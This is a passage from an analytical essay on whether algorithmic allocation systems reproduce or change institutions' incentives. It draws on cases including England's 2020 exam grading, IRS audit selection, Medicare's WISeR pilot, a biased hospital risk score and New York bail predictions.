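# Would a central AI optimiser reproduce an institution's incentives or change them?

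## What a central optimiser is, and what would count as change

A central optimiser is a computer system that works out for one authority which allocation of resources scores highest on its stated objective. The resource may be money, hospital care, an inspector's time or a supply of steel. Modest versions are already common. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) describes North American homelessness services that use predicted risk to decide who gets housing support first, and public schools that use similar tools to choose pupils for extra help. More ambitiously, Soviet economists tried to plan industry by computer, as did the Chilean government of the early 1970s.

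An authority that adopts such a system already has aims, some of them unstated. It also has proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what it really wants, such as medical spending for medical need, and years of records of its own decisions. Inheritance means that these aims, proxies and decisions carry over into the algorithm. It is hard to say whether inheritance is the usual result or whether the system changes the institution it serves, partly because "changes" can mean two different things.

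### The parts of the system

The objective is the quantity the system must maximise or minimise, such as lives saved, tax recovered or days spent waiting. Constraints are the limits it must respect, such as a budget, a number of beds or a law. Data are the records that describe people or places. A decision rule turns the data into an allocation, for instance "rank everyone by risk and serve the top hundred". Feedback is information about what happened afterwards, which shapes the next round of decisions.

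Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026), in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, compress most of this into one line. The planner looks for the rule π that will

maximise E[u(y, π(x))] subject to E[π(x)] ≤ α.

Here x is the recorded information about a person, and y is the outcome the planner cares about, such as long-term unemployment. The decision rule π(x) gives that person's chance of receiving help, and u scores the result of helping or not helping someone with outcome y. E is an average over the population, and α is the share of people the programme can serve. Together, u and y define the objective, and α sets the constraint.

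Much technical work takes everything except π as given and searches for the best rule. The authors object that the planner also chose the rest, including what to record, what to count as success and how many people to serve. A planner who expands a programme may do far more good than one who perfects its targeting. Not all of these choices were deliberate. Narayanan (2026) observes in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that traditional bureaucracies rarely state their values separately from their policies; officials settle both at once, case by case. An algorithm needs the values written down beforehand. If nobody with authority does this, the technical staff may do so, sometimes by picking whatever is easiest to model.

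The formula describes a single round, so it leaves out feedback, which matters a lot in practice. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues, in *Bridging the gap*, give the standard example of predictive policing, in which a model marks a neighbourhood as high-risk and more police go there. The police make more arrests whatever the true rate of crime, and those arrests go into the data for the next version of the model.

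### Two districts and a hundred places

Suppose an agency has 100 care places to give out across two districts, A and B. Each district has 100 patients, and all 200 are equally ill. Past spending averages 10,000 per patient in A and 6,000 in B, because B's clinics are far away and patients there go less often.

The agency first installs a model that predicts each patient's spending and ranks patients by the prediction. Suppose the model predicts the district average for each patient. Every patient in A then outranks every patient in B, and A gets all 100 places. Although no one told the system to favour A, it has reproduced a difference in access as though it were a difference in need. If each place then adds 2,000 to a patient's recorded spending, next year's averages are 12,000 and 6,000, and the retrained model ranks A above B by a wider margin.

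Now suppose the agency ranks patients by illness and breaks ties by lot. All 200 patients tie for the 100 places, so each has a one-half chance of getting one. Each district can expect 50 places on average. The split will vary from draw to draw, but in more than 95% of draws both districts will get between 43 and 57. Moon and Guha assume the same rule for what they call the cutoff category, the group in which the budget runs out, so that everyone in it has an equal chance at what remains.

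Moon and Guha compare ranking with weighted allocation, in which each group receives a fixed share of the budget. If the agency weighted the districts by past spending, A would get 62.5 places on average and B 37.5. The proxy is just as bad, but the result is much milder because the places are divided in proportion to past spending, whereas ranking turns any gap, however small, into all or nothing. Capacity also matters, since with 200 places neither the proxy nor the decision rule would make a difference.

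### What people are rewarded for

So far only the allocation has changed. An institution also has an incentive pattern, which is what its rules and measures reward and punish in practice, whatever its stated aims. The classic account is Kerr's *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (1995), an update of a 1975 article. Kerr describes universities that hope for good teaching but reward publications. Agencies that base next year's budget on this year's expenditure presumably hope for thrift but reward spending.

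One of Kerr's cases closely resembles the clinics. In Broward County, Florida, psychiatrists who examined elderly or disabled people for the courts earned $325 if they judged the person incapacitated and $125 if competent. Of 598 proceedings begun and completed in 1993, 570 ended in a finding of incapacity. We can't tell from these figures how many findings were wrong, since perhaps most people who reached a hearing really were incapacitated. But the higher fee gave examiners a reason to favour incapacity, and any resulting bias would be very hard to detect from the records alone.

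In a version of the two-district example, clinics report the illness scores and the agency pays them for each place they fill. Every patient's true score is 6 out of 10. If B's clinics report a 7 for half their patients while A's report honestly, B can expect about 67 places instead of 50. If B's clinics report a 7 for everyone, B gets all 100. A's clinics can do the same, and once both districts report 7s, either can gain by reporting 8s. Reporting 10 for every patient is the best either district can do, whatever the other reports.

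When both do it, the places split about evenly, exactly as they did under honest reporting. The clinics are no richer on average. What the agency has lost is the information: when some patients really are sicker than others, it can no longer find them. (Real clinics may be slower to cheat than this. Kerr grants that some people do a job well without any formal reward for it, and an agency can audit.)

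The example separates whether the allocation changes from whether what people are rewarded for changes, two questions that people often confuse. Either can change without the other. An agency that replaces a crude forecast of spending with a more accurate one may move places from one patient to another and still reward clinics for spending. An agency that used to draw lots among all 200 patients and now ranks them by reported illness may produce the same even split but give clinics a new reason to inflate their scores, even if it leaves their fee unchanged.

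| Rule | Expected places, A and B | How a district can gain places |
|---|---|---|
| Rank by predicted spending | 100 and 0 | Spend more |
| Share out by past spending | 62.5 and 37.5 | Spend more |
| Rank by reported illness, honest scores | 50 and 50 | Report higher scores |
| Rank by reported illness, all scores at 10 | 50 and 50 | No further gain, but honesty now costs places |
| Fixed half for each district | 50 and 50 | Nothing it reports or spends will help |

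The fixed half looks attractive in the last row, but if an epidemic strikes B, B still gets only 50. Clinics inside each district may also keep competing with one another.

The illness scores are an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its aim once people or machines are rewarded for raising it. The British economist Charles Goodhart put forward the idea in 1975 while writing about monetary policy. FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law* attributes the familiar wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to Strathern in 1997. The Lucas critique in economics is closely related, and *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) treats both as warnings that behaviour shifts once people know the measure or policy that will judge them. Kerr gives the example of an insurance company that judged the accuracy of its claims staff by counting returned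 cheques and letters of complaint. New staff soon learned the office rule, "When in doubt, pay it out!", because customers who received too little complained, while those who received too much mostly kept quiet.

Goodhart's law explains only some bad proxies. Past spending was a poor measure for district B before anybody reacted to it, whereas the illness scores were accurate until money depended on them. The agency can fix the spending problem by measuring something else, but replacing the illness scores would help little if the clinics also supplied the new measure.

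Goodhart's law can also apply without a human cheating, because a system that searches for the highest scores will tend to find the cases where the score is most wrong. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) found that the harm depends on how often large gaps occur between the measure and the goal. When extreme gaps are very rare, the kind of effect is the same whether or not the gap is related to the goal. When they are more common, the paper gives an example of over-optimisation, in which pushing the measure further damages the goal.

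### Four positions

People who write about these systems disagree about what to expect of them, and the disagreement comes down to roughly four views.

On one view, automation reproduces an institution's existing biases. Barocas and Selbst (2014), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, argued that an algorithm is only as good as its data, and that data often reflect the prejudices of earlier decision makers. O'Sullivan (2026), in *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality*, applies the argument to welfare fraud. Agencies train their models on past enforcement, and because officials have watched poor and minority families more closely, those families appear more often in the records and look riskier. O'Sullivan's main case is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of families and the system treated low income and dual nationality as signs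 of fraud. The best-known medical case is a study of models that used expected cost as a proxy for need and so underestimated the needs of Black patients, which is a real example of the two-district problem.

Others hold that algorithmic planning can escape the institution's habits, because rewriting an objective takes far less time than changing a bureaucracy. Some evidence supports this. The US tax authority audits low-income people disproportionately, although misreporting is greater among high earners. *Bridging the gap* cites research in which predicting the amount misreported, instead of the probability of misreporting, spread audits much more fairly without an explicit fairness rule. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) goes further and reviews attempts to use machine learning to design the incentives themselves, for example in auctions and taxes.

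The most ambitious kind of central optimiser would plan a whole economy. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, has said that big data will let us "finally achieve a planned economy". *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible?* (Conversable Economist, 2023) sets his claim against a sceptical reply from economists. *Artificial intelligence and modern planned economies* (Samothrakis, 2024) finds a wider revival of interest in computerised planning. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) reports a simulation in which a planner had an average welfare loss of 0.11, against 0.27 for the better of two simulated markets. Fernández Salguero acknowledges that the design favours the planner, which uses the table of what each industry needs from the others while the market's firms do not, so the result is weak evidence about real economies. *Max* (Parson, 2020)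 imagines a planner with unlimited computing power and still concludes that ordering firms to produce set quantities would leave the old incentive problems in place. Parson prefers a system that corrects market prices with taxes and subsidies.

A third group thinks the centre cannot know enough for it to matter much whether it inherits the institution's incentives or escapes them. Friedrich Hayek took this side in the debate over socialist calculation, arguing that the knowledge planning needs is scattered among people who often cannot put it into words. A nurse in district B may know which patients have nobody to drive them to a clinic, which no score records. The argument has supporters inside the AI industry. DBx (2026), on the economics blog Cafe Hayek, quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which the company Thinking Machines calls productive knowledge "tacit, local, fleeting, and held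 privately by those who acquired it". Acemoglu (2023) has asked whether AI's ability to absorb and organise data weakens Hayek's argument. Zou, in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, accepts that AI strengthens some kinds of planning but maintains that Hayek's point still holds.

The remaining view is that automation changes incentives for the worse because it concentrates power. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, describe an economic mechanism for this but don't conclude that the change is for the worse. Once AI can record what only local workers used to know, that knowledge is no longer a reason to leave control with them, and the best place for control may shift. A nurse who was worth consulting becomes a source of data. O'Sullivan adds that a rejected claimant seldom sees the score behind the decision, so the agency has less to fear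 from being wrong. If that is right, the new incentives may affect officials most, because they lose a reason to be careful.

These views can each be right about a different part of the same system. When the agency in the example ranks by illness instead of spending, it stops using an inherited proxy. But its old practice of paying per place then rewards false scores. The scores also leave out what the nurse knows, and if the agency stops hearing appeals, district B cannot report the omission. A single verdict on the whole system would hide these differences, so it makes sense to examine each step of building and running one in turn, starting with the choice of what to maximise.

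## Deciding what the system maximises

The body that commissions a central optimiser usually writes its objective, and the easiest quantities to include are those it already measures and is held accountable for. An exam regulator, for example, is accountable for grade inflation, and a tax authority for money it pays out in error. Putting such a measure straight into the objective is the first way the system can inherit the institution's incentives, and it happens before anyone trains a model.

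Officials often work to the same measures without doing much damage, because they also care about other things and have some freedom to act on them. An optimiser gives no weight to anything missing from both its objective and its constraints, even if everyone in the institution values it.

### Measured and unmeasured work

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) gives economists' standard account of what happens when an employer rewards only part of a job. When a worker has several tasks and the employer can't measure some of them well, a bonus for a measured task makes the worker try harder at it but draws effort away from the others. In the paper's best-known example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores spends less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

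Suppose a benefits officer works 40 hours a week, split between checking claims, which is easy to count, and helping people fill in their forms, which isn't. The officer finds the two equally tiring and, on a flat salary, is content to do 20 hours of each. If the value to the agency is the hours of checking multiplied by the hours of helping, so that each is useless without the other, the week's work is worth 20 × 20 = 400.

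Now the agency adds a bonus for each claim checked. An hour of checking pays slightly more than an hour of helping and is no more tiring, so the officer spends all 40 hours checking and the value falls to 40 × 0 = 0. A bigger bonus might persuade the officer to work 50 hours, but the value would still be zero, so in this example the agency does best by offering no bonus.

Real jobs are less extreme, since most officers would feel bad about abandoning claimants. The general result is milder than that: the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the reward should be for tasks that compete with it for time. Holmström and Milgrom also suggested dividing the work, so that one person does the measurable tasks for strong rewards and another does the rest on a salary.

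The agency cannot use weak rewards with an optimiser, because an optimiser always pursues its objective at full strength. The nearest equivalent is a constraint, such as requiring at least 20 hours of helping. Otherwise the agency has to find a way to measure the task missing from the objective, or leave that task to people.

### Grades that had to match the past

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of the pandemic. The exams regulator, Ofqual, had to produce grades without them. It already had a statutory duty to maintain standards over time, and the education secretary directed it to keep the distribution of grades to "a similar profile to that in previous years". The number of good grades was therefore more or less fixed.

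Ofqual (2020) described the calculation in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*. Teachers graded each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject, but for most classes the model did not use the teachers' grades. It started from the grades of the school's earlier pupils in the subject and adjusted them if this year's group had done better or worse in previous exams. It then assigned the adjusted grades to pupils in the order of the teachers' ranking.

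Ofqual's worked example shows how much the model depended on a school's past results. Over three years, 89 pupils at one school had taken a subject; six got the top grade, A*, and four got no grade. If 30 pupils with similar earlier results took the subject in 2020, the model would start by predicting two A*s and one or two pupils with no grade, whoever those pupils were. A school that had just improved got no credit for it unless its pupils had also arrived with better results.

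Ofqual had good reasons to distrust the teachers' grades. In 2019, 25.2% of grades at A-level, the exams that decide university places, were A or A*. For 2020, teachers proposed 37.7%. Earlier research had found that about a third of teachers' estimates were too high and a sixth too low, while their rankings of pupils were fairly reliable. When Ofqual tested the model on 2019 data, leaving out very small classes and assuming the rankings were correct, the predicted grade was within one grade of the actual one for more than 90% of pupils in 51 of 55 subjects.

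The calculation nevertheless lowered 39.1% of the A-level grades that teachers had submitted (about 281,000) and raised only 2.2%. Most of the reductions were by a single grade, but a student can lose a university place over one grade.

Small classes were an exception, because the results of a few past pupils predict very little. Ofqual measured size with the harmonic mean of this year's entry and the past entry, an average that leans towards the smaller number. Pupils got their teachers' grades if this average was below 5 and the model's grades if it was above 15. In between, Ofqual blended the two. A class of 8 at a school with 24 past pupils had an average of 12, so its teachers' grades got a weight of 30%.

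This exception made statistical sense, but it meant that teachers' optimism raised grades in some places and not in others. In music, where 69% of schools had small entries, the share of A and A* grades was 17.5 percentage points above the statistical prediction, compared with a difference of 0.4 points in mathematics, where 9% did. Independent schools' share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 points on 2019, compared with 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges. Ofqual's own analysis found no evidence that the process had introduced bias against any social group. But independent schools tend to have smaller classes, which probably explains a good part of their larger rise.

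Ofqual had expected some of this. It could have offset the generosity by marking large classes down further, but decided that would be worse.

### Which unpaid tax to look for

When the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) picks people to audit, it can choose to look for the largest amounts of unpaid tax from any source or for one kind of error. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of this choice in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, using about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits.

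The IRS does not record race, so the researchers used each taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood to estimate the probability that they were Black. They then calculated the gap in audit rates in two ways. One method weights every return by that probability and tends to understate the gap. The other fits a straight line relating audits to the probability and tends to overstate it. To check the direction of these errors, the team matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records that include self-reported race. The true gap should lie between the two estimates, which put the audit rate for Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate for everyone else.

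Most of the racial gap in audit rates arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low and middle earners. The IRS selects most of these audits automatically, without using race. It audited Black claimants at higher rates than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts, so underreporting alone does not explain the gap.

The main programme for choosing which of these claimants to audit is designed to find wrongly claimed credits. To test whether this objective mattered, the researchers used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected returns, which show errors even where the IRS suspected none. They simulated other ways of choosing claimants, keeping the share audited at 1.45%.

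| How the IRS chooses among claimants | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual practice, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted credit errors | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest true credit errors | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted unpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest true unpaid tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The rows based on true amounts are benchmarks, since nobody knows those amounts before an audit. The gap changes direction when the objective changes, and does so even with perfect information. (Errors of prediction widen it further, which is a matter for the next section.)

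The two objectives select returns with different kinds of mistake. Of the returns with the largest true credit errors, 80% claimed a child or other dependant who did not qualify. This error is more common among Black claimants, perhaps partly because the rules fit unmarried couples badly. Of the returns with the most unpaid tax, 86% understated business income. Some people in this group earn a good deal but hide enough of it to appear eligible for the credit, and they are disproportionately not Black.

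The IRS's choice looks a lot like the multitask problem. Auditing a claimant with substantial business income costs about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits* also points to the credit's high rate of improper payments, which rose from 24% in 2020 to 32% in 2022. Elzayn and colleagues trace the heavy auditing of claimants to a 1997 deal in which Republicans in Congress agreed to preserve the credit in exchange for tougher enforcement. But Congress does not require the IRS to put credit errors ahead of other unpaid tax.

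Switching to total unpaid tax would raise the cost of these audits nearly tenfold if their number stayed the same, so in the short run the IRS would probably have to do fewer. The researchers estimate that the extra tax detected would far exceed the extra cost. Their simulation leaves out some things a tax authority should care about, such as deterrence and how often people respond to letters. The new objective isn't neutral between groups either, as the table shows. Still, this is the clearest of the three cases, because the researchers changed the objective and held the number of audits fixed.

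### Paying contractors out of the savings

Medicare, the US public health insurance scheme for older and some disabled people, began a pilot called WISeR on 1 January 2026. In six states, doctors now need advance approval for more than a dozen procedures that Medicare used to cover without it. Six technology companies review the requests with the help of AI. The agency in charge, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), plans to run the pilot until the end of 2031. In its request for applications, CMS put wasteful care at about 25% of all health spending.

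Traditional Medicare already had a bad incentive because it pays doctors for each service. As Yaver (2026) explains in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, this can encourage them to order too many services. WISeR adds an opposite incentive. Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a contractor can earn a share of the savings its reviews produce, including savings from requests it turns down.

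There are safeguards. The coverage rules stay the same, and contractors are supposed to apply them. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* that a clinician, not only the software, has to check each refusal, and that the contractor loses its fee for any refusal that a patient overturns on appeal. The *CMS Payment Model Navigator* notes that CMS also adjusts the contractors' percentage for how well they handle the process, including doctors' experience of it. This adjustment is roughly what Holmström and Milgrom would recommend, since it rewards a task that the savings figure doesn't measure.

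The appeal rule discourages refusals less than it appears to. Suppose, for illustration, that a contractor keeps 10% of savings and receives a doubtful request for a $5,000 procedure. Approval earns it nothing, while refusal earns $500 unless the patient appeals and wins. If there is a 20% chance of that happening, refusal is still worth $400 on average, before the cost of the review. A contractor that loses its fee on appeal is no worse off than if it had approved the request. For the two choices to pay the same, each overturned refusal would have to cost the contractor $2,000. The process measures and the fear of losing the contract may supply some of that penalty, but the basic payment does not.

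None of this shows that contractors actually refuse requests they should approve. The early evidence is worrying but incomplete. Hanson reports that between January and March, CMS wrote to four of the six contractors about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials that it questioned. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained these letters and many other records by suing the agency. The EFF's *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes widespread delays and denials, and reports of harm to patients. *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) reports 5,944 denials and an 83-day wait. The number of denials doesn't show how many were mistaken, and the programme is meant to refuse some requests.

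By contrast, federal officials told Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, that advance approval can reduce fraud and contain costs. The savings may be small at first. In *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model*, KFF independently projected a modest effect in the first year because the procedures account for little of Medicare's outpatient spending and relatively few patients use them. Neither the letters nor the projection measures what has happened to patients' health or to total spending.

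WISeR also changed Medicare's incentives more than it reproduced them. Traditional Medicare had made very little use of advance approval. But the new incentive came from a payment contract and would exist even if the companies reviewed every request by hand.

### Reading, disputing and replacing an objective

Defenders of algorithmic allocation can reasonably reply to all three cases that people can read a written objective, argue about it and replace it, whereas the habits of a thousand officials are hard even to describe. The tax study supports this. The researchers could rerun the selection of audits with another objective and see who would bear the burden, but no one could rerun 2014 with officials who had different instincts.

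Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) give a more formal version in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*. They divide an algorithm into a prediction and a decision rule that acts on it, and conclude that a planner who cares about equality should put that concern entirely in the decision rule. For example, an employer might predict performance from past reviews but suspect that the reviews were unfair to one group. Distorting the prediction would throw away information, so the employer does better to keep the most accurate ranking within each group and set a lower threshold for the group that the reviews undervalued.

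The same separation would have clarified the exam problem. Suppose a pupil has a 60% chance of a B and a 40% chance of an A. Ofqual wrote that grading pupils too low would do far more harm than grading them too high. If grading too low is twice as harmful, awarding the B has an expected harm of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and awarding the A has an expected harm of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The pupil should then get the A, even though a B is more likely. Applied nationally, this rule would raise grades, which the minister had directed Ofqual to avoid as far as possible. A more accurate prediction could not have settled the dispute, because it was about values.

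The theorem applies less well to the tax case. The IRS does not know taxpayers' race, so it cannot set a separate threshold for each group. More importantly, the theorem takes the recorded outcome as given, whereas the IRS could choose whether to predict credit errors or all unpaid tax. That choice was a policy decision made before there was any prediction to adjust.

Rambachan and colleagues also show that algorithms can reduce discrimination by private firms below the level human decision-makers would produce. The result depends on firms fully disclosing the data, training procedure and decision rule to the regulator. It also assumes that groups do not differ in the relevant outcome once the regulator accounts for recorded characteristics. Whether a written objective is easier to contest in practice seems to depend heavily on disclosure and timing.

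England's exam algorithm came closest to the ideal. Ofqual published the method in detail on 13 August 2020, the day pupils received their A-level results. On 17 August the authorities gave way and let each pupil have the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated grade, as Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records. Changing the habits of several thousand schools would probably have taken far longer than four days. But the objective had been open to dispute well before then. In a consultation before the results, 89% of respondents had supported the aims of the process, and 54% had supported giving more weight to statistics than to teachers' grades. Widespread objections came only when people saw how those aims affected particular pupils.

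The IRS keeps its audit selection rules confidential, with good reason, since people who knew them could arrange their returns to avoid an audit. Researchers had long suspected a racial gap in audits, but according to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI, they could measure it only after the president ordered agencies in 2021 to assess racial equity and the Treasury Department shared its data. Until then, the objective was explicit inside the agency but of little use to outsiders.

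The pattern is nearly the reverse with WISeR. Anyone can read the payment rule and work out what it rewards, but finding out what the contractors did was much harder. In June 2026 Democratic lawmakers were still pressing CMS for more data (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*), and the EFF had to go to court. Although the rule is public, it has not been replaced, and a system is difficult to correct once it is running.

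Someone judging a proposed system can therefore ask for more than its objective. The most useful document would be a table like the one for tax audits, showing the results for each group when the same people are run through at least two objectives. Ofqual had the teachers' grades by early June 2020. It could probably have published a rough version of such a table, including the share of grades the model would lower, some weeks before pupils received their results.

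## Choosing what the model predicts

An agency can choose a sensible objective but have no record of the outcome it wants. Anyone who builds a predictive model for that agency has to train it to predict a proxy that the agency does record. This proxy is called the training target, or label.

The model learns from past cases, each of which pairs facts about a person, such as age and earlier diagnoses, with the value of the target. A program searches for the formula that would have predicted those values with the least error, and the agency then applies the formula to new people. If the target is a poor stand-in, a more powerful program will just predict it more accurately.

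The institution's own decisions have usually shaped these records. Those decisions affect the outcomes, such as arrests in predictive policing. They also determine whose outcomes are recorded, since a company never learns how the applicants it rejected would have done.

### Spending as a stand-in for sickness

Many American hospitals run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex conditions extra nursing and closer monitoring. Places are scarce, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used product at a large teaching hospital. The software gave each patient a risk score by predicting their medical costs. It did not use race. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme.

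The main sample had 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white ones, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Among patients the software rated very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

The score was a sound forecast of spending, since Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients. The researchers attribute much of this difference to unequal access to care, which was also the problem in district B.

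To see how much this mattered, they simulated a programme without the disparity. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. Black patients' share of those put forward for the programme rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This is a benchmark, not a forecast, because the swaps relied on knowing how ill each patient actually was.

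Changing the target achieved less than that, though still a lot. The researchers trained new models on the same kind of records and varied only what the models predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The new target may cause part of the remaining gap, because patients who seldom see a doctor have fewer recorded diagnoses as well as smaller bills.

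Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer then confirmed the finding on more than 3.5 million patients. The manufacturer and the researchers tried a target that combined predicted cost with predicted health. They measured bias by counting the extra chronic conditions that Black patients had compared with white patients at the same score. That number fell by 84% from nearly 50,000, according to PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow up care in hospitals is racially biased*.

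*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) repeats the original study's caution that it covered a single algorithm at one medical centre. The manufacturer's national check addresses much of that concern. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) also found a similar result among high-risk patients. It compared targets using a score for how differently a model learns about two groups. The score showed a clear difference between Black and white patients when the target was total cost, but no significant difference when the target was active chronic conditions. Among lower-risk patients, differences remained whatever the target.

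### When extra information does harm

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that giving a model more data can make its predictions worse when there is label bias, meaning that the recorded outcome differs systematically from the true one.

Suppose a model already uses some facts X about each person, and its designers are thinking of adding another fact, Z. They train the model on the proxy Y′ but care about the true outcome Y. The authors prove that adding Z changes the model's average squared error on Y by

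G − 2C.

G is how much Z improves predictions of the proxy, and it is never negative. C is the average covariance between the fuller model's predictions and the true outcome among people with the same X, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. If the proxy and the true outcome are identical, C equals G, and adding Z reduces the error on the true outcome by G. If C is zero or negative, any improvement on the proxy comes with a larger error on the true outcome.

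Policing is the paper's main example, and these invented numbers illustrate the mechanism. Two districts each have 100 frequent offenders and 100 occasional ones. In one year, police arrest 80 frequent and 40 occasional offenders in the heavily policed district, and 40 frequent and 10 occasional offenders in the lightly policed one. Neither the offenders nor the police change their behaviour the following year.

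| | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
|---|---|---|
| People arrested last year | 120 | 50 |
| Frequent offenders among them | 80 (67%) | 40 (80%) |
| Expected to be arrested again | 80 (67%) | 17 (34%) |

People with a record in the heavily policed district are more likely to be arrested again but less likely to be frequent offenders, because it takes less offending there to acquire a record. Suppose a supervision scheme has 50 places for these 170 people. A model that predicts arrest using each person's district will fill every place from the heavily policed one, reaching about 33 frequent offenders. Without the district, the model would give all 170 the same score, and 50 people drawn at random would include about 35 frequent offenders. Using the district therefore makes the scheme slightly worse at reaching frequent offenders and shifts the whole burden of supervision onto one district.

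An agency cannot determine from its arrest records whether to leave location out of a model, because they don't show who really reoffended. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues therefore took 25,918 felony cases from a large US county and simulated reoffending under a range of assumptions. The model without location did better if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record, and worse if they were sufficiently more likely to. An agency has to decide which assumption is more believable.

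Health records allow a better test because they cover illness as well as spending. The paper trained two models to predict cost, using synthetic data released by Obermeyer and colleagues that mimic the real patients. One model used all 150 available predictors. The other used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past spending and demographics. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it also selected more Black patients. An agency that has to use a bad target can therefore limit the damage by choosing the model's inputs carefully.

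That doesn't make it safe to remove race from every model. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (2024) examines predictions of colorectal cancer, where records of family history are less complete for Black patients. Black patients made up 66.1% of the higher-risk half when the model left out race and 74.4% when it included race, because the race-blind model had underestimated their risk. The fault was in the family history data used as an input, while the target was comparatively sound.

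### Defendants whose outcomes nobody sees

The best-known evidence that a model can depart from its institution's habits comes from New York's bail courts. When judges there decided whether to release a defendant before trial, state law required them to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to return to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a model on past cases to predict that risk.

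Someone in jail cannot miss a court date, so the records showed outcomes only for defendants whom judges had released. Researchers call this problem selective labels. A judge might see 100 defendants with identical files and release the 50 whose relatives have come to court. If 5 of those released later fail to appear, a model without data on relatives will estimate a 10% risk for all 100. If 20 of the other 50 would also have failed to appear, the true figure is 25%. The model's estimate would make it seem that the judge had jailed 50 people needlessly.

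Kleinberg and colleagues got around this by using the fact that New York assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and that some judges were much more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The researchers start with the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are all on record, and let the model choose 10 more to jail. They then compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the strict judge released, without having to guess what jailed defendants would have done if released. The method can only test the effect of jailing more people, because there are no outcomes for defendants whom even lenient judges detain.

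The model clearly chose better than the stricter judges did. In a broader simulation, which did have to estimate outcomes for jailed defendants, the model could cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in failures to appear. The paper calls failures to appear "crime" for short. The researchers also found that the model could make these gains while reducing racial disparities. Judges had released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear.

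Judges may have had reasons the data don't show. UChicago Crime Lab (2024) examines this possibility by reanalysing the New York cases with a method developed by the economist Ashesh Rambachan. The method tests whether any set of preferences, combined with accurate predictions and some private information, could explain a judge's decisions. Rambachan himself estimated that at least 20% of New York's judges made systematic mistakes about the risk that defendants would fail to appear. This is a more modest claim than the simulation suggests, but it still leaves much room for improvement.

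The same files could have produced a model that inherited the judges' habits if the target had been whether the judge released the defendant. Kleinberg and colleagues built such a model too. It did better than the judges, presumably because it smoothed out their inconsistencies, but not as well as the model that predicted court appearances. That model's predictions could differ from the judges' decisions because whether someone turns up depends mainly on the defendant. Court appearance is still an imperfect target, because a person who could not get time off work counts the same as one who fled. These results come from simulations, so they don't show how judges would use the scores.

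### Interviewing people in order to learn

Employers also have outcome data only for the people they chose. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) examined 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in areas such as consulting and data science. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants from their applications alone, yet only 10% of interviews led to a hire.

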